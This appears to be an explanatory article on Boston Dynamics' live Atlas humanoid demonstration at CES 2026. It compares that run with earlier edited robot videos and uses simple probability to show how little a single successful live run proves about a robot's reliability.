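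In these experiments, each policy on the real robot also performed only a single recording of five to seventeen seconds, whereas on stage Atlas walked about for minutes under an engineer's direction. Steering requires another layer, which turns the operator's commands into a continuous supply of movements to imitate. Sleiman and colleagues left adding this layer to their system for future work, but they cite earlier examples. In one, from computer animation, a user steers a simulated figure while software searches a library of recordings for the piece that best fits each command. In another, a real robot used learned policies in stage performances, with animation software supplying the movements. Boston Dynamics may well have had something similar for Atlas by January 2026.

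The policies in *ZEST* also assume a flat floor that is not slippery, and the stage in Las Vegas met that condition.

Boston Dynamics has continued with this approach on the product Atlas. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi report in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* that the product version is easier to simulate than the prototype because its body has only two types of motor unit. The company also still uses model-based control. It combined the two methods in its November 2026 experiment with wheels, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

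### Getting up from the floor

To stand up from lying on their back, a person has to move their weight over their feet. Human hips and knees fold in only one direction, so the feet end up well in front of the trunk, and the person must swing the trunk forward, roll over or push with the hands. Atlas doesn't need to do any of these. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, published the day before the event, reported that it can pick itself up using only its feet.

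Reporters at CES did not describe the movement joint by joint, but the range of the joints explains how it is possible. The robot's hips turn much further than a person's, so they can bring the feet back beside the body while the trunk is still on the floor. The legs then push almost straight up, as if from a deep squat. If the hips and chest end up facing different ways, the waist can turn to line them up again.

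The robot also has to keep its balance as it rises, and a low body tips faster than a high one. The pendulum equation assumes a constant height, so it gives only a rough estimate here. With the centre of mass at 0.5 metres, an offset of 1 centimetre grows to about 4.6 centimetres in half a second, compared with 2.5 centimetres at full height. The software therefore has less time to correct an error at the start of the movement than at the end, although a fall from the lower height would also be shorter.

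How Boston Dynamics programmed the movement is unknown. It could plausibly have used a learned policy, because the policies in *ZEST* had already brought the real Atlas back to its feet at the end of a forward roll and an army crawl. Those movements copied recordings of people, but no person could rise the way Atlas did on stage, so a policy for that movement would probably have learned from an animation. Engineers could also have designed a routine by hand in which the feet take all the weight as soon as the trunk leaves the floor. Either way, the engineer on stage probably only had to start the movement.

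### Turning the head, torso and arms

Bones, muscles and ligaments stop a human neck from turning all the way round, but a robot's joints are usually limited by their wiring. A cable that crosses a joint twists as the joint turns and would tear after a turn or two. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the product Atlas has no cables across its joints, so its motor units can turn without limit. They add that such cables are the main cause of hardware failures in these units, so removing them also makes the robot more reliable. The prototype on stage is an older design and may solve the problem differently, for instance with sliding electrical contacts.

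Turning its head like an owl was one of the easiest things Atlas did, though it looks remarkable. The head is light and turns on the spot, so the robot's centre of mass hardly moves. The spinning hands were easy for the same reason. Sleiman and colleagues found that the simple control loop in each joint is adequate for the head and wrists, and they gave the policy little power to correct those joints.

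Turning the torso is harder because it is much heavier. When the waist motor turns the chest to the left, it pushes the hips and legs to the right with equal force. Friction under the feet has to resist this twist, and if the torso speeds up too suddenly, the feet slide. The controller must also allow for the arms, which stick out and swing round with the chest. No person can make this movement, so it can't be recorded with human motion capture. For such cases, Sleiman and colleagues used animations drawn specifically for the robot, including one in which Atlas stands on its hands and rotates its back. In that experiment, too, the policy sometimes had to depart briefly but widely from the animation to stay balanced.

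## What did earlier Atlas videos show, and what did they leave out?

Before CES, most people who had seen Atlas move had seen it in a video that Boston Dynamics shot and edited itself. TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) called these videos carefully edited and said the company had closely guarded the prototype. There is no evidence that Boston Dynamics faked any of them, but a genuine video can still mislead viewers, most often through the choice of take. An editor who has twenty attempts at an action can use the best and discard the rest.

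### Backflips, parkour and gymnastics

In late 2017, Boston Dynamics released a video in which the hydraulic Atlas jumped up and down boxes and did a backflip. In *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills*, the robotics journalist Erico Guizzo recalled at first mistaking it for computer-generated imagery.

A parkour video followed in October 2018. Atlas jumped over a log and then leapt up a set of 40-centimetre steps without breaking its pace. According to the company's description of the video, the robot used computer vision to locate itself relative to visible markers. Software can spot a known marker much more easily than it can recognise a log and judge how far away it is.

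In 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Raibert*), Raibert said that a video of Atlas climbing three big steps, probably the 2018 one, took 109 tries over about six weeks, and that the company filmed all of them. Some failures had nothing to do with the steps. The robot might collapse as soon as someone told it to start, or a part might break and spray oil.

The engineers kept changing the program during those weeks, so the early failures came from a worse version of the software than the one in the video. The figure therefore does not mean that Atlas succeeded once in 109 attempts. Raibert said the final version had "a high percentage of success" and that showing it was therefore not cheating. That is a fair defence if the percentage was high, but he did not give a number.

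Boston Dynamics did give a success rate for its 2019 gymnastics video, in which Atlas did a handstand, forward rolls and turning jumps. CTV News' *Rise of the robots* quotes the company's caption, which put the rate at about 80 per cent. Viewers could not have worked that out from the video, because a clean run looks the same however often the robot fails.

### The dance video

At the end of 2020, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas dancing to the song "Do You Love Me" with Spot and a wheeled robot called Handle. The video had nearly 24 million views within about a week. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Boston Dynamics Taught Its Robots to Dance*, Aaron Saunders, then the company's vice president of engineering, explained how the team made it.

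The opening two minutes were one continuous shot. The team had spent months composing the dance and testing it in simulation, and had upgraded some of Atlas's hardware to give it more power. Filming took only two days, much of it spent working out how to move the camera among the robots. The robots performed the routine several times, and sometimes stumbled, fell or needed repairs. Saunders said the dance was repeatable and "not a snippet of something that we did once".

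A two-minute shot without a cut is good evidence that Atlas could keep its balance through a long and varied routine, but no evidence that it could sense where it was. Raibert said that almost all of the company's dances run on a fixed schedule, so once someone presses "go", the robot plays out its steps without using sight or sound. If Atlas had started two metres closer to a wall, it would presumably have hit it.

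In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent used the term "blind gymnast", borrowed from Nvidia's director of robotics, for a robot that can do a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to its surroundings. The term doesn't quite fit the dancing Atlas, which did react to its own body to stay upright.

Saunders also compared Atlas to a helicopter, because it needed a lot of maintenance for every hour of operation, whereas Spot was more like a car. The amount of maintenance matters to a buyer, but viewers can't see it in a video of any length or in a live show of a few minutes.

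### The 2021 parkour video and its outtakes

In August 2021, two hydraulic Atlas robots ran an obstacle course on the second floor of Boston Dynamics' headquarters. They crossed banked panels, jumped a gap, ran up and down stairs, vaulted over a balance beam and finished with backflips in unison. *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips*, the company's account, is unusually frank about the filming.

Atlas got the vault right about half the time. In the other runs it cleared the beam but lost its balance and fell backwards. Ben Stephens, who led the work on the robot's control software, said every movement had a small chance of failure, and that over almost 90 seconds of continuous action "those probabilities add up". The team had run the two robots together for the first time only two weeks before.

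In one nearly perfect take, one of the robots stumbled slightly after the backflips as it pumped its arm in celebration, a gesture the team had never tried straight after a flip. The company thought most viewers would never notice, but the engineers replaced the gesture with one they had already tested. The crew kept filming until it had a take that satisfied everybody, so the video left out small flaws as well as falls.

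Boston Dynamics released a behind-the-scenes video, *Inside the Lab*, at the same time, and Euronews (2021) reported that it showed Atlas falling flat on its face during practice. The company had shown failures before. Digital Trends' *This Boston Dynamics robot is way smarter than its shelf-stacking fail suggests* describes a clip that Raibert showed in a 2017 talk, in which Atlas drops a box, staggers backwards, pulls over a trolley and collapses. Raibert says such talks usually include a long string of outtakes.

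The company was also open about the scripting. Futurism quotes Stephens as saying that the robot was not "magically deciding to do parkour" and that the run was more like a choreographed skateboard video. But Atlas sensed more of its surroundings than it had in the dance. Its engineers gave it a rough map, and it used a depth camera to find the actual obstacles. According to Boston Dynamics, if someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would find it and jump there, but if the box was moved much further, the robot would fail to find it and stop.

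This ability to adjust was the main technical advance, and the video was a poor way to show it. Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Dynamic Duo Tackles Obstacle Course* (2021) pointed out that such progress is hard to see in a demonstration video, because robot makers often edit out failures. If the box stays where the engineers expect it, the robot has nothing to adjust to. A video in which somebody kept moving the box between runs would have been more informative. An edited video can therefore hide how well a robot adjusts while making it look more reliable than it is.

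### The electric robot on video

Boston Dynamics introduced the electric prototype in April 2024 with a short video. The robot got up from the floor and turned its head and torso to face the other way, much as it did in Las Vegas almost two years later.

After that, the videos mostly showed the robot doing warehouse work, such as picking up and carrying objects, according to Jud (2025), in *Boston Dynamics*. In March 2025, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas running, crawling and rolling, and it disclosed how it had trained these movements. But when a video cuts from a run to a crawl, viewers cannot tell whether the robot could have switched between them without an engineer stopping it and loading a different program.

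Later in 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute published results on handling objects. The robot's policy learned from human demonstrations, and the Toyota Research Institute said such models need fewer demonstrations to learn a skill as they improve. Boston Dynamics' account includes an uncut video of Atlas sorting parts of a Spot robot. Atlas folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a bin and placed other parts in it, then cleared a second bin behind it. A single policy controlled the whole sequence, and a short instruction in words started each of the three stages.

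Knowing who is in control is especially important with this policy because its training data came from an operator with a headset, who guided Atlas through the task many times. Footage from one of those sessions would look very much like footage of the finished policy, with the same robot moving the same parts. A viewer could tell them apart only from a company statement or a view of the whole room.

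Outside journalists had also filmed the prototype before CES. Boston Dynamics invited *60 Minutes* to watch Atlas learning to work at a Hyundai plant, and CBS News published the transcript of the report as *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*. The programme had also seen the hydraulic robot in 2021. An outside crew's footage is more trustworthy than the company's own because the crew can ask who is steering and keep filming when something goes wrong. Still, the company decides when the crew may come, and the broadcaster edits the footage to fit a programme.

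### How a genuine video can mislead

Besides choosing the best take, an editor can make a robot look better than it is by joining pieces of several takes. Suppose a robot picks up a part in one attempt but drops it on the way to the shelf, and in another attempt starts with the part in its hand and places it correctly. An editor can join the two so that the robot appears to complete a job it has never done.

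Some robot videos are also sped up. In 2012, Travis Deyle, who founded the robotics site Hizook, discussed a video from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a robot called the PR2 folded towels. The robot needed 20 to 25 minutes for each towel, but the video ran at 50 times the real speed, so each one took about half a minute on screen. The video's title mentioned the speed, but the technology site CNET still reported that the robot could fold up to 25 towels a minute, which is at least 500 times the true rate.

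Deyle's other examples concern help that the viewer does not see. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania filmed small drones flying in formation. The drones got their positions from a system of 20 cameras around the room that cost tens of thousands of dollars. PETMAN, a two-legged robot that Boston Dynamics built before Atlas, drew its power through a cable. It also had a safety line, but one of Deyle's readers noted that the line hung slack, so PETMAN was carrying its own weight.

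A familiar setting also helps the robot, though less obviously. When engineers have built the course themselves and rehearsed on it for months, the robot's software may depend on details such as the height of a step or the grip of the floor. The markers in the 2018 parkour video are a visible example. The video shows only that the robot can climb those particular steps, not that it can climb steps in general.

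The last problem is failing to disclose teleoperation. Deyle cites a video of the PR1, an earlier robot from Stanford University, tidying a room. A person controlled the robot throughout, and Deyle thought any sensible viewer would have assumed otherwise. Boston Dynamics faced the same criticism over BigDog, a four-legged robot that a person drove up hills by remote control. Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company had wanted to show the legs working and had not thought about autonomy, and that the criticism was understandable.

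BigDog is a useful precedent for the stage run. Its videos were good evidence of how well it walked on rough ground, regardless of who was steering. They misled only viewers who took them as evidence about its decision-making. At CES, Boston Dynamics avoided that misunderstanding by telling the audience about the operator.

### Labels and checks

Deyle proposed printing a label such as "Under Teleoperation", "Scripted Motions" or "50 x Realtime" in the corner of the video. A note in the description was not enough, because people embed videos on other sites without the description. A commenter who had worked at Willow Garage, which made the PR2, said the company already required the exact speed on every frame.

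Other readers objected that a label like "External Camera Localization" means nothing to the general public. Deyle replied that a small label does no harm to those who ignore it. Deyle also argued that labels serve the researchers' own interest, because if a video makes it look as though drones can already navigate without outside cameras, nobody will be impressed when a team actually achieves it five years later.

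Evan Ackerman, who conducted the IEEE Spectrum interview about the dance, later wrote similar advice for the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video* asks researchers to state on the video itself whether they have changed its speed, whether it combines several experiments, and whether the robot relies on outside power, computers or positioning. It also asks them to say how people control the robot, from a human in the loop through scripted actions to full autonomy. It recommends showing one uninterrupted take before any close-ups, and perhaps 15 seconds of failures at the end.

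By this standard, Boston Dynamics has a mixed record. The dance would have needed the label "scripted actions", and the 2021 parkour run something like "partial autonomy". The company disclosed both facts, but in interviews and a blog post rather than in the videos. The 80 per cent success rate was in a caption, where people who saw the clip elsewhere would have missed it. The company left this information out of the videos partly as a matter of style. Raibert had the final say over the editing of most of them until about 2020, and he followed a rule of "no explanation", which makes for good videos but excludes such labels. He thought a robot should do something worth showing and that titles only get in the way.

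Viewers can check whether a video shows a whole task in a single shot. NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* quotes the roboticist Ludovic Righetti on a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Righetti noticed that the only unbroken shot longer than a few seconds was of a slow walk on flat ground, and that all the other shots lasted two or three seconds. He said that never showing a whole task in one shot usually suggests that the robot does not perform the task well. Scientific papers in the field always require uncut footage.

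This is a sound rule of thumb, but editors also cut for pace, so a short shot can come from a robot that works well. A long shot shows only that separate takes weren't joined together. The opening of the dance video passes Righetti's test, yet the company filmed the routine several times and the robots were following a script. A viewer still needs to know how many attempts there were and what the robot would have done if something in the room had been different. Only the people who made the video can disclose the number of attempts. The best evidence of how the robot handles changes is footage of someone interfering, for example by moving an object just as the robot reaches for it.

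### Atlas on wheels

The video of Atlas jumping on wheels came out on 9 November 2026 and lasts 2 minutes and 50 seconds. Maxam (2026), in *Boston Dynamics gives Atlas humanoid robot a strange upgrade*, gives its title as "Atlas on a Roll". The robot moves quickly from side to side, balances on one wheel, lifts itself off the floor and makes the spinning jump. Each wheel is an ordinary scooter rim, attached to the ankle with a single custom adapter.

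The Korea Times reported that Atlas completed the jump on its first attempt. If so, the footage of it was not chosen from several takes. The three steps took 109 tries, and simulation training explains the difference. Andy Wu, the controls engineer behind the experiment, trained the robot in simulation, and Maxam reports that the training covered millions of scenarios. Atlas still failed many times, but in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

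A first attempt that works is therefore good evidence of successful sim-to-real transfer. The engineers had no failed jump to learn from, so the simulator must have matched the real motors and wheels closely. A single success is weaker evidence of reliability, because it does not show how often the robot would succeed again. The Korea Times made the claim only for the jump, so the other movements may have taken several tries. It also did not report who counted the attempts or whether the robot had practised smaller jumps beforehand.

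Some reports claimed more than the video could show. The Robot Report, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that the video demonstrates that learned and model-based control work better together than either does alone. That may be true, but demonstrating it would require the same robot to try the same movements under each method separately. The Robot Report also wrote that Atlas could switch smoothly between rolling on flat ground and stepping over obstacles, but The Korea Times mentions no obstacles in its description of the video.

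Boston Dynamics called the wheeled robot a research platform and said it had no plans to sell one. Wu's next question was how the policy would respond if one of the motors failed. That is more relevant to safety than a pirouette, and a video of it would be informative even if the robot fell over.

### What the stage run added

Earlier videos had already shown most of what Atlas did on stage. In April 2024 it got up from the floor and rotated its torso, and by March 2025 it was running and rolling, which are harder than walking. A slow walk on a level floor was also the only thing Tesla had been willing to show in a long shot.

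In Las Vegas, Boston Dynamics could not choose the best take, speed up the robot's movements or join two attempts together, as it could when editing a video. If Atlas had fallen, the audience and everyone watching the live stream would have seen it. The demonstration also included a plain statement about the operator while people were watching. The number of rehearsals remained unknown, as it usually does with videos.

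The uncut video of Atlas sorting Spot parts was more informative about the work Hyundai has in mind than the stage run, because it showed the robot handling objects while a policy controlled its movements. Boston Dynamics selected the video, so it is weak evidence of how often Atlas would succeed. The stage run couldn't show that either, because Atlas never attempted the task there.

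## What can one live run prove that an edited video cannot?

A live run is stronger evidence than an edited video because the company cannot discard a failed attempt. Simple probability shows how much stronger it is, and how little a single success establishes, even in a live run.

### One attempt against twenty

Suppose a robot completes a routine in 10 per cent of its attempts. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A film crew that records 20 takes therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one clean take, compared with 10 per cent for a single live run on stage.

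| True success rate | At least one clean take in 20 | One clean live run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 10% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 80% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 95% |

The strength of the evidence for a good robot over a bad one is the chance that the good robot would produce it divided by the chance that the bad one would. If the good robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent, the good robot is 9.5 times as likely to produce a clean live run, but only about 1.14 times as likely to produce a clean video chosen from 20 takes. A viewer who starts out thinking the two robots equally likely should be about 90 per cent sure of the good one after the live run, but only 53 per cent sure after the video.

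The video's figure depends on the number of takes. With five takes it would be 2.4 to 1, and with one take it would be 9.5 to 1, the same as for the live run. An uncut video of the only attempt is therefore as informative as a live run if the viewer trusts the company about the number of attempts, which a live audience doesn't have to do.

A live run is much less useful for telling a fairly good robot from a very good one. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time is only 1.19 times as likely to complete a single run cleanly as one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Yet in a factory, the less reliable robot would fail four times as often.

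A live audience also sees how the run ends. *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026) describes five filmed trials in which a Unitree G1 moved a 14.9-kilogram case forward by swivelling it left and right. In every trial, the gait worked, for about 16 seconds on average, until the robot tilted too far, a safety trigger stopped it, and it fell. The researchers were testing only the gait and reported every fall, but an editor could have cut each clip just before the fall and shown five successes. At CES, the audience watched Atlas from its start on the floor to its closing gesture.

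### How little one success establishes

Statisticians often calculate the lowest success rate compatible with a result. By the usual 95 per cent standard, they rule out any rate that would produce a result at least as good less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot with success rate p completes n independent runs in a row with probability p^n, so the lowest compatible rate is the p for which p^n = 0.05.

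| Clean runs in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One clean run therefore rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. A much higher rate is far more plausible, but the run alone can't rule out the possibility that Atlas usually fails and happened to succeed this time.

The last row of the table is closest to what customers expect. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, concluded from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots such as Stretch succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent. Demonstrating the higher figure would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

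A walk of several minutes contains hundreds of steps, but counting each one as a separate trial does not raise the lower limit on the success rate for the whole routine. If Atlas took 299 steps without falling, the table gives a lower limit of 99 per cent for its success rate per step. A robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps completes 299 in a row only 5 per cent of the time, which is the same lower limit for the whole routine as before.

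Asking how often the robot falls is more informative. If falls occur at a constant average rate, a walk of T minutes without one rules out rates above about 3/T per minute. A four-minute walk without a fall is therefore still just compatible with an average of one fall every 80 seconds. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes a test on harder ground, in which a humanoid walked across several staircases and flat surfaces for four minutes without a fall or physical help. To show that a robot falls no more than once per eight-hour shift, its makers would need about 24 hours of walking without a fall.

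These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely quite true. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid called Alex that walked up to a door and pushed it open 11 times without a failure. By the formula, that supports a success rate of at least 76 per cent. But all 11 runs used the same door in the same laboratory on the same night, so whatever made the first run easy probably made the other ten easy too. The environment can also drift from day to day, which is why *Mulligan* (2026), which describes a system for training robots on real hardware, does not directly compare success rates from different rounds of testing.

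### A success rate belongs to a particular routine

Even 59 clean runs would establish a success rate only for that routine, floor and operator. Atlas began the demonstration by getting up, and two studies of that movement show how much such details matter.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, tested the G1 on six kinds of ground. The robot's built-in, hand-designed routine for getting up from its back worked on firm, flat concrete, but on bricks and stone tiles the arms sometimes got stuck between bumps, and on snow the robot slipped. Over all six surfaces the built-in routine succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for the researchers' learned policy. Someone who had watched the built-in routine once, on concrete, would probably have seen it succeed and not known that it often failed on other surfaces.

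The starting position can matter just as much. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a controller that had learned to copy a single get-up movement. The controller succeeded in all 1,000 attempts from the position in which that movement begins, but in 49.7 per cent of attempts from 1,000 random positions, produced by dropping an unpowered robot and letting it settle. Atlas was already lying on the stage when Jackowski introduced it, so its team could choose the position. The demonstration therefore did not show whether Atlas could get up just as well after an accidental fall.

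A live run also tests the operator. An engineer who has rehearsed on that stage may steer the robot away from a loose cable or slow it down before a turn, where a less experienced one might not.

### Is going live evidence in itself?

On a more favourable reading, the decision to go live is itself evidence that Atlas performed reliably in rehearsal. The audience saw one run, but Boston Dynamics had presumably seen many. A fall in front of the world's press would have been embarrassing, so the company was unlikely to take the risk unless Atlas nearly always succeeded.

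Suppose the company gains B from a clean live run, compared with showing a video, and loses C from a fall. Going live is worthwhile on average only if the success rate is above C/(B + C). If C is nine times B, the success rate must be above 90 per cent. If they are equal, it need only be above 50 per cent. Going live is therefore strong evidence that the company expected a high success rate only if a fall would hurt it much more than a clean run would help.

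An incident in October 2026 makes that claim less certain. Unitree released a video in which its new humanoid, the H2-X, did a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. According to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), the robot failed a side flip at a live event in Hangzhou the next day and lost part of a leg. The day after that, Unitree's shares rose 20 per cent. Other news may have driven the price, and the shares might have risen further without the accident, so the rise doesn't prove that falls are harmless, but it shows that a public failure need not ruin a robot maker.

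Hyundai probably had more to lose. People readily forgive a robot that breaks while attempting a flip, and some users of the Chinese social network Weibo called the accident a natural part of technical progress. It is harder to excuse a factory robot falling during a slow walk. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a fall in Las Vegas would have damaged Hyundai, even if that assumption doesn't hold for some other events.

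A company can reach a high success rate either by building a better robot or by choosing an easier routine. Boston Dynamics chose a walk on a level floor, with gestures and no objects. Its willingness to go live is good evidence that it trusted Atlas with that routine, but little evidence of how Atlas would handle harder ones. Teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge could not choose their tasks this way, and He and colleagues note that robots fell in 26 of the 46 trials there. In 25 of those 26, people had to help the robot recover.

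Outsiders also have to take the rehearsals on trust. They do not know whether Atlas completed the routine a hundred times beforehand or five, or whether the team removed a movement that kept going wrong. The more strongly the company's willingness to go live suggests that Atlas was reliable, the less the run itself adds. If that decision already implies a success rate of at least 90 per cent, a clean run was to be expected, and nearly all the evidence lies in rehearsals that only the company saw.

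### Reliability, autonomy, generality and usefulness

People who call a robot "mature" or "ready" may mean that it is autonomous, reliable, general or useful. Reliability is how often the robot succeeds at the same task under the same conditions. Generality is how well it copes with unfamiliar tasks, objects and places. Usefulness is whether its work is worth more than it costs. A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. Stretch unloads boxes reliably and usefully, but Rivière and Denain point out that an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

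The live run was most informative about reliability, and only for one routine. Its success makes it unlikely that Atlas usually fails at standing up, walking and waving on a level floor.

The live run was less informative about autonomy, and the audience knew about the operator only because Jackowski told them. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (June 2026), Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher in robotics at Purdue University, said viewers should take a demonstration "with a very big pinch of salt" unless the company or research paper explicitly calls the robot completely autonomous. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), also counts recovery and continued operation as parts of autonomy. By that definition, a robot that works alone but needs someone to pick it up after a fall is only partly autonomous.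 Atlas did not fall in Las Vegas, so the run didn't test its recovery.

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ars Technica that it is practically impossible to capture in a single demonstration how well a robot generalises. A robot that can pour a glass of wine may not be able to pour from any bottle into any glass in any room, which Levine called "a lot harder than having a robot do a backflip in one stage demo". Patel advised viewers to ask whether the robot is in a completely new environment or repeating a task in the place where it learned it.

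Levine also co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, so he has a commercial interest in robots being judged mainly on generalisation. But the company's results support the point. Rivière and Denain describe its robot opening a lock with a key, which looks impressive on video. Across the set of challenge tasks that included the key, the company's robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time, and the demonstrations did not show the robot opening locks it had not trained on.

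Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University and co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that people who see a humanoid dance mistakenly assume it can do everything a person who dances can do. Someone who can walk across a stage and wave can almost certainly also pick up a strip of roof trim, but engineers have to develop these skills separately in a robot. Hurst added that many start-ups exploit the mistake to raise money. He competes with those companies and with Boston Dynamics, but the mistake is real, and it applies to a walk as much as to a dance.

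A robot's usefulness depends on speed and cost as well as success, and a walk on stage doesn't measure speed or cost. An uncut, hour-long video from Figure, an American humanoid maker, of its robot sorting packages is a better example. Rivière and Denain put the robot's reliability at over 95 per cent and its speed at about a quarter of an average worker's. A slow robot can still be useful because it can work 20 hours a day, though at that speed it would do only about five hours' worth of human work.

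### What better evidence looks like

Levine's own standard is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real environments. Robotics has no agreed minimum number of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a set of simulated test tasks, calculates that with 10 trials, a measured success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials per task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, gives the same minimum for physical robots. It adds that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on how many different objects the robot tried, since a hundred attempts with one car part don't show whether it can handle another.

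The test's design matters as much as its size. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 trials on real robots at the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The trials were blind, in random order, and with controlled starting positions, so that nobody could favour one policy by placing the objects more conveniently for it. The team also repeated tests under changed conditions, and success rates fell on most tasks. Stage routines are designed to succeed, but the team deliberately made its tasks hard enough for the robots to fail about half the time, because differences between policies show most clearly at that success rate.

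Researchers can also pick the best take without meaning to deceive anyone. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of how to collect training data for mobile robots, reports the best of three saved versions of each policy, after testing each version 20 times per task. The paper acknowledges that this makes the success rates too high. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best of them would score about 59 per cent on average.

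In November 2026, Fu and colleagues published the recent evaluation that most closely matches the skills Atlas showed on stage. They trained a single policy to walk, run and get up, and tested it on Tiangong 3.0, a Chinese humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 64.5 kilograms. In simulation, a get-up counted as a success only if the robot raised its torso above 1 metre, and nearly upright, within five seconds and kept it there for another half-second. The policy succeeded from 98.3 per cent of 1,000 random fallen positions.

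The researchers then kicked the real robot while it was standing, walking or running, and reported every attempt.

| Robot was | Kicks | Stayed up | Fell and recovered | Shut down to protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The robot stayed up or got up again in all 59 attempts in which the policy stayed in control, a success rate of 100 per cent. If the nine shutdowns count as failures, the rate is 59 out of 68, or 87 per cent. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is how good the policy is or how often a person would have to help the robot. Readers can choose between them only because the researchers published all the attempts. But nobody measured how hard the kicks were, so another laboratory could not repeat them exactly, and the team was testing its own robot.

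Separate results for each task are also more informative than one overall figure. In *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid crossed five kinds of terrain 20 times each, without human intervention during the crossing. It succeeded 98 times out of 100, but both failures came at a 70-centimetre gap, where its success rate was 90 per cent. A single live demonstration of the gap crossing would most likely have succeeded, and viewers would not have seen the problem.

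Some humanoids are now tested repeatedly before they start work. Xinhua's *Inside a humanoid robot's final exam* (2026) describes balance checks, repeated walking and reliability tests in Tianjin, China. Boston Dynamics could provide much better evidence about the Las Vegas routine without any new experiment, by publishing how many times Atlas rehearsed the final version and how many of those rehearsals ended in a fall or a correction by the operator.

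## How did it compare with other live humanoid demonstrations?

Outsiders do not have those rehearsal figures, so the next best way to judge the Las Vegas run is to compare it with other humanoids' performances in front of an audience, including some by other robots called Atlas.

### Was it the first time in public?

Jackowski welcomed Atlas "for the first time ever in public", and an Associated Press story carried by WBUR also described the event as Atlas's first public demonstration. TechRadar did too, though its writer recalled in the same article seeing an Atlas at a DARPA contest more than ten years earlier.

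Atlas was unveiled in July 2013 and appeared before the public that December, at DARPA's Robotics Challenge trials at a motor-racing circuit in Florida. DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013) announced that admission was free and open to the public, and that all the teams using a government robot had the same model of Atlas. DARPA (2013) reported thousands of spectators on the first day, who went quiet as each robot attempted a task and cheered when one did well. The trials were slow to watch. Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was a Bust*, recalled that robots had up to 30 minutes for each task, drew their power through cords and wore safety lines that kept them from hitting the ground.

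DARPA removed the safety lines for the finals, held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Six teams had an Atlas that DARPA had provided, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris and climb four stairs.

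The most successful Atlas was Running Man, which belonged to a team from IHMC, a research institute in Florida. It fell twice on the first day, but on the second it finished all eight tasks in just over 50 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*, and placed second among 23 teams. The operators, working from a garage away from the course, then started a victory routine they had programmed for the crowd. Running Man walked in a circle, lurched on a hip it had damaged the day before, and fell.

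In Jackowski's defence, outside teams had programmed and operated those robots, so the contest was not a demonstration by Boston Dynamics. But in the summer of 2017, Raibert presented a hydraulic Atlas on stage at a student conference in Massachusetts. Jackowski's phrase is therefore true at most of the electric robot, which Boston Dynamics had shown only in videos and to invited visitors since introducing it in April 2024.

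### A test that the robot makers did not control

The 2015 finals are worth a closer look because the teams, unlike Boston Dynamics at CES, had little control over the conditions.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects accounts from the teams and reports that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically, an operator marked an object, such as a valve, in a camera image or laser scan. Software then located the object more precisely, planned the walk to it and kept the robot balanced, and the operator could adjust individual footsteps. The operators could not see the robot directly, and the only data link that was always open carried 9,600 bits a second, far too little for ordinary video. In Las Vegas, by contrast, the engineer was close to the robot, and the robot did not have to find any objects.

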